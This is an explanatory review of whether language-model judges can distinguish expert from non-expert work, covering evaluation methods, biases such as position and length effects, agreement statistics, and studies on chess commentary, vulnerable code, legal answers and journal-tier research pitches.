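# Can language models tell expert work from non-expert work?

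## What it means to tell expert work from non-expert work

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that writes text in reply to a prompt. An *LLM judge* is a model prompted to score, rank or choose between pieces of work, usually because human reviewers would cost too much or take too long. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) studied LLM judges of chatbot answers, on topics from travel writing to coding, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Models have since been used to judge more specialised work. They now mark many of the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that developers use to rank other models. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) note in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* that the AI conference AAAI added an AI reviewer to the panel for its 2026 submissions. If such a judge can't tell skilled work from work that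 only sounds skilled, bad code passes review and weak papers are accepted.

*Expert work* can mean either work by people with recognised skill in a field or work that meets their standard. These two definitions are easy to confuse.

### Two answers about passwords

Suppose a website owner asks how to store and manage users' passwords and gets two replies (both invented for this example).

A practitioner in a hurry writes five sentences about password security: "Store salted hashes instead of the passwords themselves, using a slow hashing scheme with the work factor set as high as the login servers can handle. Add a keyed hash on top and keep the key in separate hardware. Refuse any password on a list of leaked passwords. Don't make people change passwords on a schedule. Require a change if there is evidence of a break-in."

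(A hash is a one-way scrambling of the password. The salt is a random value mixed into each one, so that two users with the same password don't end up with the same hash. The cost makes every guess expensive for a thief who has the file.)

A fluent beginner writes a full page on password security, with headings and a friendly summary. The beginner recommends protecting the passwords with strong, industry-standard encryption and requiring at least 15 characters, with capitals, digits and symbols. The beginner would also have everyone change their password every 90 days and pick a security question when they choose it. The other recommendations are to limit failed login attempts and let people use password managers.

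The beginner's page reads better, but about half of it is wrong. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards agency NIST's guidance for federal systems, requires salted hashing and forbids scheduled password changes, rules about mixing character types, and prompts to use security questions when choosing a password. The encryption advice is the worst part. Encryption is reversible, so a thief who gets the key along with the database gets every password.

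Beginners naturally make these mistakes. Ion, Reeder and Consolvo (2015), in *no one can hack my mind*, asked 231 security experts and 294 non-experts for the most important things they did to stay safe online. Changing passwords frequently was named by 21% of non-experts, compared with 2% of experts.

### Four tasks that look like one

The question "Can a model tell which answer is the expert's?" combines at least four questions, because four different things could make the model's reply correct.

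One version of the task is *inferring the author's level*, in which the judge reads a text and guesses how skilled its author is. Whether the guess is right depends on who counts as an expert. Ion and colleagues counted anyone who reported at least five years of working in or studying computer security. An expert by that definition can still write a bad answer, and a beginner can copy out the NIST rules, so the quality of a text doesn't always match the level of its author.

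In *ranking work of known quality*, something other than the judge sets the order beforehand. This can be a hard fact, such as whether a program passes its tests. Researchers can also build the order themselves. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model answer 30 legal tasks at three quality levels by varying the prompt, so the intended order existed before any attorney read the answers. When neither approach is possible, researchers use a *proxy label*, a stand-in for quality such as citations or acceptance by a journal. Proxies can mislead. Yang and colleagues decided against using court outcomes to measure the quality of legal briefs, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts and a weak one can win when the law clearly favours its side.

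In *matching experts' preferences*, the right answer is whatever the experts chose, with no outside standard to check it against. They may have chosen it for any reason, including one they couldn't put into words.

In *marking against written criteria*, the judge is given a standard to understand and apply, so it does not need one of its own. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models the written guidelines for labelling texts in finance, law and biomedicine, then compared the models' labels with the ones human experts had agreed on.

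A model could easily pass one of these tasks and fail another on the password answers. It might pass on authorship by correctly guessing that a practitioner wrote the terse reply with the unexplained "keyed hash", yet it may well fail on quality by choosing the beginner's reply as *better*, which is longer, tidier and covers more topics. Another model might know that encryption is the wrong advice but attribute it to a careless professional, and so pass on quality and fail on authorship. Predicting preferences is a separate task from both. A panel of security engineers might mark the practitioner down for leaving out login limits, or might not care, and a model that agrees with NIST on every point could still mispredict the panel.

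When a judge uses written criteria, its scores depend on the quality of those criteria as well as on its own ability. Suppose a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points, is built from the NIST text and gives one point each for a slow salted hash, a separately stored key, a list of banned passwords, a limit on failed logins, a 15-character minimum for passwords used on their own, and support for password managers. The practitioner gets the first three points and the beginner gets the other three, so a judge that applied the rubric flawlessly would score the two answers equally. If the rubric also takes off a point for each practice that NIST forbids, the beginner loses three (for character mixtures, scheduled changes, and security questions) and drops to zero. The scores now differ because the rubric is better, with no change in the judge's ability.

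The legal rubrics that Yang and colleagues used do include negative criteria of this sort. But no list is complete, and experts rely partly on *tacit knowledge*, know-how they use without having written it down. If recognising expertise takes expertise, the judge needs its own to assess whatever the list leaves out.

### How to run an LLM judge

A program combines the question, the work and some instructions into a prompt, sends it to the model, and extracts the verdict from the reply. The design choices are about what to include in the prompt.

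Zheng and colleagues describe three ways to set up the judging. With a *single score*, the judge sees one answer and gives it a number. In a *pairwise comparison*, it sees two and picks the better one or declares a tie. With a *reference answer*, it also gets a correct or exemplary solution to check the work against. These can be combined. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), for instance, has the judge score one student's mathematics solution at a time, using a rubric and a reference answer.

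Scoring each answer separately takes fewer judgments, but Zheng and colleagues warn that the scores may miss subtle differences between two answers and may shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise comparison gets at the subtle differences more directly, but 100 submissions make 4,950 pairs. It also only ranks the answers, so the judge would name a winner even if both password answers were dreadful.

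Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers, sorts the methods by what the judge grades against: nothing, a reference answer, general criteria, criteria written for the specific task, or another answer. This is worth checking in any study of LLM judges, because rubrics can differ greatly in how much they help the judge. Feuer and colleagues used a general rubric. Their judge compares two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considers how much weight each should have, and then gives a verdict on a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". A rubric written for the password question would include the requirement that passwords be hashed, but with these general criteria the judge has to know that already.

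A reference answer can also help a model tell expert work from non-expert work, but it risks treating one route to a good answer as the only one. Suppose a third reply advises the owner to store no passwords and let an outside login provider handle them. That might be the best advice of the three, but it would match almost nothing in a reference answer about hashing. Nagl raises the same worry about law exams, where a student may reach a defensible result through reasoning that isn't in the model solution.

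A judge may also favour whichever answer comes first (or last), and this *position bias* can ruin a test without anyone noticing. If the practitioner's reply comes first in every pair, a judge that always chooses the first answer scores 100%. RewardBench, a widely used set of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, lists the preferred answer first throughout, so Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, randomised the positions before testing any judges on it. They explain that running the judge again in the same order doesn't reveal the bias, because a judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdicts each time.

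Running each pair twice, with the answers swapped, does help. As Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) write in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, reversing the order "cannot change which summary is better". So if the verdict flips, the researcher knows that at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, even without knowing which answer is better. Zheng and colleagues count a win only when the same answer wins in both orders and call everything else a tie. For large tests, they also mention assigning the positions at random so that the bias averages out, which needs less computation. Zarei and colleagues add an explicit "Equal" option so that a judge with no preference doesn't have to pick a winner.

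The order of the options can also affect rubric scores, because choosing a score from a list is a bit like answering a multiple-choice question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) therefore tries shuffling the score options.

A judge can survive the swap without being able to tell expert work from non-expert work. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer survives it every time. Length here is a *surface cue*, a feature that often accompanies quality but isn't part of it. On the password question, this judge would choose the beginner's answer because it is longer.

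### Accuracy, rank correlation and kappa

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match the correct label. It has to be compared with the score expected from guessing, which is 50% in a pairwise comparison without ties and 33% when there are three equally common grades. The size of the test matters too. Random guessing gets 12 or more pairs right out of 20 about a quarter of the time, so 60% on 20 pairs is almost no evidence of skill. On 200 pairs, guessing scores 60% or higher only about three times in a thousand.

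When a judge puts several items in order, the usual measure is *rank correlation* (Spearman's rho), which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match, with 0 for no relation. If *d* is the gap between an item's rank in one ordering and its rank in the other, and there are *n* items without ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

When a test has three quality levels, swapping two neighbours lowers rho from 1 to 0.5. Single values are therefore coarse, so researchers average over many tasks. A correlation can also be perfect when the grades are wrong. As Nagl notes, a judge that gives every exam three points too many has a correlation of 1 with the true grades. The ranking is still correct, but exams that should fail can pass.

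Accuracy has a worse problem when expert work is rare, as it usually is. If 20 of 100 submissions are expert work, a judge that calls all 100 ordinary is 80% accurate but finds none of the expert work.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p<sub>o</sub>, with the agreement that chance would produce, p<sub>e</sub>, given how often each side uses each label:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

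For the judge that labels everything "ordinary", p<sub>o</sub> is 0.80. Chance agreement is 0.80 × 1 for the ordinary label plus 0.20 × 0 for the expert label, which is also 0.80. Kappa's numerator is the difference between these two values, so kappa is zero.

A judge with some skill might find 12 of the 20 expert submissions and wrongly label 8 of the 80 ordinary ones as expert. Its verdicts are correct for 84 submissions, only four more than before. But p<sub>e</sub> is now 0.68 (0.2 × 0.2 plus 0.8 × 0.8), so kappa is 0.16 / 0.32, or 0.50.

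| Judge and submissions | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything ordinary; 20 of 100 are expert | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| Finds 12 of 20 expert, promotes 8 of 80 ordinary | 84% | 75% | 0.50 |
| Finds 6 of 10 expert, promotes 9 of 90 ordinary | 87% | 75% | 0.41 |

The bottom row shows that kappa also depends on how common expert work is. This judge is exactly as skilled as the one above it, correctly identifying 60% of expert work and 90% of ordinary work, but expert work is scarcer, so accuracy goes up while kappa goes down. When labels are very lopsided, kappa can fall towards zero even though raw agreement is high, and *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves it out of the main results for that reason. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) goes further and argues that kappa measures the wrong thing when the truth is known, since its purpose is to compare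 two fallible labellers. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two classes, stays at 75% in both rows. Kappa is still a reasonable choice where the "truth" is another person's opinion, so long as the share of each label appears next to it.

### Why a score needs expert agreement beside it

For most specialised work, the "correct" answer is another person's opinion, and experts differ. Suppose a model judge matches a security engineer's choice on 68% of pairs. That is poor if a second engineer would match the first on 95%, but as good as a colleague would do if the second engineer would also match on about 68%. The usual benchmark is therefore *expert agreement*, the rate at which experts reach the same verdict on the same work. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) formalises this comparison, using the probability that the model does at least as well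 as a randomly chosen human annotator.

The judge and the experts should be scored against the same standard, and Nagl complains that they rarely are. Studies often score the judge against the majority of several experts but score the experts against each other, which makes the judge look better by comparison. For example, if every pair has a right answer, and three experts and a judge each find it 80% of the time, independently, then two experts agree on 68% of pairs. The majority of the three experts is right about 90% of the time, so the judge agrees with it on about 74% of pairs. The judge then appears six points better than the experts, although all four are equally accurate.

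High agreement among experts doesn't prove that they are judging the quality of the work either, because, as Yang and colleagues caution, raters can agree by responding to the same surface cues. If a panel of busy engineers skimmed the two password answers and all chose the one with headings, they would agree perfectly, and a judge that matched their choices would have learned to prefer headings.

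## Guessing an author's expertise from text or code

Programs predicted people's skill from their writing well before anyone used an LLM as a judge. In *Picking the Amateur's Mind*, Scheible and Schütze (2014) predicted the strength of 130 chess players from their comments on 182 games, which they had annotated on an online forum. The study used a *trained classifier*, a program that learns from labelled examples which features of a text are associated with each group. A *prompted language model* instead gets instructions, perhaps with a few examples, and otherwise relies on its original training. If a trained classifier succeeds, the text contains a signal of expertise, but an LLM judge may not detect it.

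Chess has an unusually good measure of expertise. A player's Elo rating rises and falls with results, and the gap between two ratings predicts how the players' games will go. If players *a* and *b* have ratings R<sub>a</sub> and R<sub>b</sub>, the expected score of *a* (1 for a win, half for a draw) is

E<sub>a</sub> = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>b</sub> − R<sub>a</sub>)/400</sup>)

so a player with a 200-point lead should average about 0.76 points per game. "Expert" here only meant the stronger half of the sample, though, and the average rating was 1462, far below master level.

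The best classifier had an F1 score of 75.3 out of 100, compared with 33.6 for giving every player the same label. (F1 combines the share of work labelled expert that really is expert with the share of expert work that the classifier finds. The figures here average the scores for the two classes.) Ranking all the players was harder. The best rank correlation was 0.40, and a simpler version worked only for players in the middle third of the ratings.

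Stronger players wrote moves in notation ("Nd5") and called the two sides white and black. Weaker players called the opponent "he" and used the past tense more. Surprisingly, chess terms like "tempo", "checkmate" and "blunder" pointed to weaker players, who seem to overuse them. None of these features depends on whether a comment is correct, so a player who used perfect notation but misjudged which side was winning would still look strong.

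By 2024 a general-purpose model could make such guesses without being trained to. GPT-3.5 read dating-profile essays of about 300 words and predicted whether the author had a college education much more accurately than guesses based on population averages, though it did no better than such guesses at predicting age. But people describe themselves in dating profiles, and a degree is a very loose measure of skill at any particular task.

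### Code

The most direct test would be to give a model an expert's and a novice's attempts at the same programming task and ask which one the expert wrote. A brief search of the research on code found no such test.

On a related question, *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) prompts language models to match a piece of C++ code to one of several candidate authors, using one to three samples of each author's work. The more detailed prompts point the model to indentation, naming, structure and favourite algorithms or libraries. This tests whether a model can identify an author, which it could do without judging the author's skill. *Modeling Programming Skills with Source Code Embeddings for Context-aware Exercise Recommendation* (Silva, Sena and colleagues, 2026) is closer in aim because it models skill itself, but it uses embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the code) instead of prompting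 a language model to judge skill.

It's also unclear what "expert-level code" would mean. A tool called pycefr sorts Python constructs into six levels, from simple print statements up to metaclasses. *Towards Identifying Code Proficiency through the Analysis of Python Textbooks* (Rojpaisarnkit, Robles and colleagues, 2024) compared these levels with the order in which 12 introductory textbooks present the constructs. The levels matched the textbook order about 80% of the time, with more disagreement over advanced constructs. But the levels describe what a reader needs to know to understand the code, so they are a weak measure of the writer's skill. The paper cites an earlier study of four Python libraries in which most contributors wrote mostly basic-level code. This isn't surprising, because a good programmer has no reason to use an advanced construct where a simple one works.

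### Experts and laypeople describing the same pictures

*Studying Expert-ese* (Schacht and Delucchi Danhier, 2026) comes closer to the missing test. It analyses the ExpLay corpus, which contains 130 spoken German descriptions of architectural pictures by 13 architecture students and 13 laypeople. The two groups were matched by age, gender and whether they were multilingual. Everyone had the same task, so differences of topic or genre can't explain the results.

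A small neural network trained on the descriptions reached an F1 score of 0.88 (on a scale from 0 to 1). A simpler classifier trained on six structural features, such as word length, reached 0.73. The 0.88 is probably too high, because it comes from the best of ten training runs on a tiny dataset. Each speaker also contributed about five descriptions, so if some were in the training set and others in the test set, the network could have scored well partly by recognising the speaker.

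The prompted language model, LLaMA 2, did much worse. It scored 0.35 without examples and 0.61 with a few. Giving every description the same label would also score about 0.35. The descriptions therefore contained signs of expertise that the prompted model mostly missed. This is weak evidence about current models because the LLaMA 2 version was small, dates from 2023 and had not been trained to follow instructions.

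### Statistics reports and the problem of genre

Colando, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing*, trained a classifier that sorted texts into student, expert and LLM writing with 99.46% accuracy. It used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of features that best separate the groups. The features were the rates of 66 grammatical and stylistic habits, such as using first-person pronouns and contractions.

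The three groups were 691 student reports from before ChatGPT was widely used, 278 published articles and 4,908 passages by language models, so always answering "LLM" would be correct 83.5% of the time. The classifier made only eight mistakes on 1,470 test texts, and its balanced accuracy is still about 98.5%, so the imbalance isn't the main problem.

The main problem is that the groups wrote different kinds of text. The students wrote coursework reports on one of four datasets, the experts wrote articles for statistics journals and a magazine, and the models continued academic papers. A classifier can separate coursework from journal articles without measuring statistical skill.

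Colando and colleagues illustrate this worry with a second classifier, which they applied to each fifth of the student reports. On average, it gave the middle fifth of the pre-ChatGPT reports a 97.2% probability of being student writing, but gave the opening fifth, roughly the introduction, only 32.6%. The same students wrote both parts, so a difference in skill presumably doesn't explain the gap between the introduction and the methods.

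Student reports from 2024 and 2025 look more like expert writing than earlier ones. They also look more like LLM writing, with longer words and more participles ("highlighting", "suggesting"). But two of the habits most typical of the experts, using "be" as the main verb and leaving out who did something, became less common in the student reports. Colando and colleagues suggest that students may be getting closer to expert style only as a side effect of picking up language models' habits. If so, a report can become more like expert writing on this measure without its statistics getting any better.

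### Prompted models reading messages and questions

Three studies have prompted larger and more recent models to guess what people know. *Can AI Guess What You Know?* (Watanabe and Ishimaru, 2026) used 27,188 messages from 43 users of a company's Slack. Seven models extracted skill-related terms from each person's messages and judged whether the person knew them, maybe knew them, or had given too little evidence to tell. Then 27 of the users rated their own knowledge of the terms from 0 to 100, without seeing the models' estimates.

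The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was off by 21.13 points on average, and the worst, GPT-4o, by 33.38. Watanabe and Ishimaru don't report how well a constant guess would do. If the self-ratings were spread evenly over the scale, always answering 50 would give an average error of about 26 points, lower than that of five of the seven models. Errors tended to be large for people with very few messages. Beyond that point, more text didn't reliably help, and errors varied about as much for heavy users as for moderate ones.

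In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) had 40 students research topics in chemistry, computer science and business with a chatbot. Before each of their 1,270 queries, the students rated their own expertise on a five-point scale from Novice to Expert. GPT-4.1 then predicted the rating from the query and the student's typing rhythm, with an average error of 0.398 points. Without the typing data, the error was 0.488.

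About half the queries (651) were labeled Novice, and always answering "Novice" would give an error of 0.95, which is lower than that of all four earlier methods in the comparison. More importantly, GPT-4.1's prompt included ten other queries from the same student, with the student's ratings. The model was instructed to estimate the student's usual level from them and normally adjust it by no more than one step. Much of the accuracy could therefore come from copying the student's past ratings. Performance did fall when the examples came from other students. The comparison did not include a program that ignores the new query and repeats the student's most common rating.

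One student who rated themselves an expert asked the chatbot for everything it knew about two scheduling methods. Without the typing data, the model wrongly labelled the student a novice because the request was so broad. But experts ask broad questions too, sometimes to save time.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, found the opposite mistake. They prompted GPT-4o to label users' queries about a business data platform as novice (0), intermediate (1) or expert (2). Across 1,198 workplace queries, those from experts averaged 0.528 and those from intermediate users 0.431. The difference is statistically significant but not much use for judging individuals. An average of 0.528 means the model labeled at most about a quarter of the experts' queries as expert.

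Li and colleagues then had users answer timed questions from certification exams with an AI assistant's help. This time novices got the highest expertise score, 0.670, compared with 0.439 for experts. The novices' queries were about twice as long and had more jargon, because novices often repeated the wording of the exam questions, despite instructions not to copy them. An expert had probably written that wording, so the judge was detecting expertise that wasn't the user's. With only 13 people and 177 queries, the exact scores don't mean much, but copied wording would mislead any judge that treats technical language as a sign of knowledge.

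### What the measures of expertise are worth

These results are hard to compare because the studies define "expert" differently and because the score from always guessing the same answer varies widely between them.

| Study | Method | Measure of expertise | Result | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheible and Schütze | Trained classifier | Elo rating | F1 of 75.3 | 33.6 |
| Schacht and Delucchi Danhier | Trained network | Studying architecture | F1 of 0.88 | About 0.33 |
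| Schacht and Delucchi Danhier | Prompted model | Studying architecture | F1 of 0.35 to 0.61 | About 0.33 |
| Colando and colleagues | Trained classifier | Published article or coursework | 99.46% accuracy | 83.5% |
| Watanabe and Ishimaru | Prompted models | Self-rating, 0 to 100 | Error of 21 to 33 points | About 26, if ratings are evenly spread |
| Park and colleagues | Prompted model with the user's past ratings | Self-rating, 1 to 5 | Error of 0.40 | 0.95 |

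Elo is the best of these measures because it comes from performance, and players can't raise it by sounding knowledgeable. Studying a subject is weaker evidence of expertise, and Schacht and Delucchi Danhier call their architecture students semi-experts. Publication shows that reviewers accepted an article, but published articles have also been through editing that student reports haven't. Li and colleagues used job roles to estimate what people knew about each part of the platform, but people who do the same job can differ in what they know. Seniority, a natural label for code review, has the same weakness.

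Self-rating is the easiest measure to collect and the hardest to interpret. Park and colleagues checked it against a nine-question quiz given after each student's research session. Students who rated themselves Novice averaged between 5.1 and 5.8 correct answers, depending on the subject, while those who chose Proficient or Expert averaged more than 7. So self-ratings are informative about groups. But few students were in the top group, and the quiz came after 25 minutes of research, so it also measured what they had just learned. Some students also changed their ratings within a session, raising them as a topic became familiar or lowering them when they met a concept they didn't know.

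The Slack ratings have no such check. Two colleagues with equal knowledge of a tool could easily rate themselves 50 and 80, and a model that measured their knowledge perfectly would then fail to match at least one of those ratings. A model could also predict self-ratings very well by detecting confidence, and would then rate an overconfident beginner as highly as the beginner does.

### Recognising a style and recognising quality

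A model that correctly spots the practitioner behind a password answer may still misjudge the answer, and a high test score can hide this.

Suppose experts answer 80% of a set of questions correctly and novices answer 40% correctly, independently of each other. A judge sees one answer from each and has to pick the better one. It can't check the answers, but it can tell which one is the expert's and always picks that. Only the expert is correct in 48% of pairs (0.8 × 0.6), and only the novice is correct in 8% (0.2 × 0.4). When exactly one answer is correct, the judge therefore picks it 86% of the time (48/56).

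Despite that score, the judge's accuracy is zero when the expert is wrong and the novice is right. A judge of quality would be most useful in those cases, since in other cases the user could just check the author's credentials. Anyone looking only at the score would probably conclude that the judge recognises correct answers.

If the practitioner's password reply wrongly recommended an old, fast hashing scheme in the same terse wording, it would still sound like a practitioner's, and a judge of style would have no reason to rate it differently.

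Researchers would need to vary authorship and correctness independently to separate the two abilities, using right and wrong answers from both experts and novices. They could also rewrite a wrong answer in an expert's style and see whether the judge's preference changes. None of the studies above does this. The closest is an accidental experiment in Li and colleagues' exam sessions, where novices borrowed expert wording and the judge rated their expertise higher.

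A model can judge an answer correctly and still misjudge its author's expertise, so poor results at guessing expertise are only weak evidence that the model can't judge the work.

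## Ranking work whose quality is already known

If a judge does well at ranking work of known quality, what that shows depends on where the known ranking came from. Researchers have based it on repaired security flaws, on instructions to write better or worse answers, and on the verdicts of journals, reviewers and later authors.

### Secure and vulnerable code

Code has some of the most reliable quality labels. The CVE database is a public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. When developers fix one in open-source software, the project's history keeps the versions of the function from before and after the fix. *TOSSS* (Damie, Ertan and colleagues, 2026) pairs these versions. One pair comes from MiniUPnP, a networking program that attackers could crash by making it use a null pointer.

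The judge sees both versions in random order and answers A or B. The basic prompt only asks which version the judge prefers, and a second prompt asks which is more secure. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model chose the repaired version, out of 500 pairs in C or C++ and 500 in Java.

| Model | C/C++ | C/C++, asked about security | Java | Java, asked about security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
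| GLM-5 | 87.8 | 88.0 | 83.6 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 84.6 | 85.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.4 | 88.4 | 83.4 | 84.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85.8 | 89.0 | 81.4 | 83.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 83.8 | 86.0 | 79.2 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6 | 86.6 | 80.2 | 82.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.8 | 84.0 | 78.2 | 81.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.2 | 79.8 | 73.8 | 83.0 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 71.9 | 72.1 | 73.2 | 77.3 |
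| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 71.0 | 77.8 | 74.2 | 79.6 |
| Codestral 2508 | 68.0 | 60.8 | 64.6 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.2 | 66.0 | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 64.4 | 67.8 | 65.8 | 69.6 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 48.0 | 54.8 | 48.8 | 58.8 |

On 500 pairs, random guessing scores between about 46% and 54% in 95% of trials, so Mistral Large 2512 does no better than chance when the prompt doesn't mention security. The top four models are too close together to rank. Asking about security adds only two or three points on average, so most models already tended to choose the repaired code. Oddly, Codestral 2508, a model built for programming, scores lower when asked about security. Anthropic's newer models do better than its older one, and most models in the table now have successors that probably score higher.

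The scores may still overstate the models' knowledge of security. A repair often adds a check, so the repaired function may tend to be longer and look more careful. A judge might then beat random guessing, the only baseline that Damie and colleagues give, by picking the longer version. The repairs are also public, so they may be in the models' training data. Finally, the judge can compare the two versions to find where the code changed, which a reviewer who has only the vulnerable version cannot do.

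The label is reliable, but it only means that one reported flaw is gone. It also has little to do with the author's expertise, since the same person may have written both versions.

### Legal answers at three levels

Most legal work has no equivalent of a repaired vulnerability, so Yang and colleagues created the differences in quality themselves. The 30 tasks in JudgmentBench come from a collection that the legal AI company Harvey built to resemble work at large law firms, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief or a checklist for closing a share purchase. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 answers to each task at each of three quality levels. The prompts differed only in a "quality profile", which set analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance all to "excellent", all to "good" or all to "intermediate". A lawyer with over 30 years of experience thought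 the differences were realistic for the work of junior lawyers.

Then 51 practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judged the answers. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs. The table shows how often each judge favoured the answer with the higher intended level. Guessing would give 50% in both columns, since a tie between rubric scores counts as half.

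| Judge | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

Comparisons were also quicker, at a median of 1.9 minutes each, compared with 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

Pooling the lawyers' judgments on each task gives a rank correlation with the intended order of 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. Pooling can produce a correlation as high as 0.908 even when individual lawyers are unreliable. Each pair of levels received about 17 judgments per task, and if 17 independent judges are each right 67% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time.

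The rubrics did badly partly because they rarely separated the answers. When Yang and colleagues compared the lawyers' scores on single criteria across levels, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. GPT-5.4's problem was instead that it deducted more points from better answers, probably because longer answers give a marker more to object to. From the lowest level to the highest, it awarded an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points for merits and deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 for faults. The net scores were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, so the best answers scored lowest.

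GPT-5.4 also agreed only weakly with the lawyers on how to order the levels. The rank correlation between their orderings averaged 0.200 with rubrics and 0.375 with comparisons. GPT-5.4-mini was closer to the lawyers despite being smaller, with correlations of 0.242 and 0.611. This may be because it relies on more of the same surface cues as they do. Yang and colleagues tried to predict each judge's choices using only features such as word count, reading ease and the number of headings. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.67 for the lawyers, 0.57 for GPT-5.4 and 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini.

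The biggest problem with this test is that the answer with the higher intended level is also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. A program that always picked the longer answer would score higher than every judge in the table. Claude Opus 4.8's 89% could come from legal judgment, from favoring longer answers, or from both.

To test how much length mattered to the lawyers, Yang and colleagues had 12 of them judge 300 of the pairs again. They kept each excellent answer but regenerated the weaker one, making it longer by about as much as it had been shorter. The lawyers had preferred the excellent answer in 70.3% of these pairs, but now preferred it in only 43.7%.

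Suppose length helps an answer by *L* points when it is longer and hurts it by the same amount when it is shorter, while everything else about the excellent answer adds *Q* points. Then

50 + Q + L = 70.3
50 + Q − L = 43.7

so *L* is 13.3 and *Q* is 7.0. With length balanced, the lawyers would prefer the excellent answer about 57% of the time. This doesn't prove that they were biased, because a longer answer may contain more useful analysis. But it leaves little of the original preference that clearly comes from anything else. The follow-up tested only lawyers, so nobody knows how far Claude Opus 4.8's score would fall.

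The intended order may also not be the one experts would choose. Lawyers with four to seven years of experience preferred the intended better answer 74.3% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those with at least 20 years. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference may be due to chance. If the difference is real, either the most senior lawyers are worse judges, or they don't think the "excellent" answers are much better. In the second case, a model's ranking could match the intended order perfectly and still differ from the expert judgment it was supposed to match.

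### Management research in four journal tiers

Academic journals also sort work when they decide what to publish. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) uses these decisions to label 120 management research pitches. A language model extracted each pitch, a summary of 120 to 150 words, from a published article. The pitch gives the research question, theory and approach but leaves out the results, authors and journal. Its label is the tier of the journal that published the article: exceptional, strong, fair or limited. Management scholars on the team had sorted 19 journals into these tiers.

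Each tier has 30 pitches, so a judge that guesses at random or puts every pitch in the same tier gets 25% right.

| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
| Journal editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Eleven frontier models, average | 31.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the eleven | 38.8% |
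| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |

The frontier models were among the most capable general-purpose models of early 2026. GPT-5.5, tested later, scored only 27.1%. The fine-tuned model was Qwen3-4B, a small model that Gong and colleagues trained further on 4,479 other pitches labeled with their journal tiers. The editors' majority-vote figure excludes the 31 pitches on which they tied, so it isn't quite comparable with the other figures. But even counting half of those 31 as correct would bring the editors to only 44% of all 120.

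Much of the frontier models' trouble in rating management research pitches was in using the scale. Six of the eleven never called a pitch "limited", and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in one tier. Frontier models did far better when comparing two pitches from different tiers. GPT-5.2 chose the higher-tier pitch in 78.7% of 300 pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77.3% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 74.0%. GPT-4.1 scored 76.0% before fine-tuning and 84.3% after it, so the advantage of fine-tuning was much smaller than in the rating task.

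A rough model shows how a judge can be decent at pairs and poor at tiers. Suppose the tiers are evenly spaced, a distance *d* apart, and the judge's estimate of each pitch has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the judge correctly orders two pitches that are *k* tiers apart with probability

Φ(kd / √2)

If it also has the tier boundaries, it correctly classifies a share Φ(d/2) of the pitches from the top and bottom tiers, and 2Φ(d/2) − 1 of those from the two middle tiers.

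Half of the 300 pairs came from neighbouring tiers. A judge needs a *d* of about 0.72 to get 78.7% of these pairs right, and with that *d* it would put about 46% of pitches in the correct tier. GPT-5.2 placed only 31.0% correctly. For the fine-tuned GPT-4.1, the same calculation gives about 53%, close to its actual 55.0%. So fine-tuning probably taught the models where management scholars draw the lines between tiers, and also somewhat improved how they ordered the pitches.

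It is less clear what the models learned that improved their ordering. Gong and colleagues argue that they learned the field's unwritten standards, a form of tacit knowledge. A simpler possibility is that they learned which topics and methods appear in which journals. Gong and colleagues reply that if surface cues revealed the tier, the same models would not have scored at chance before fine-tuning. This isn't convincing, because a model can't tell which cues go with which tier until it has learned from labelled examples.

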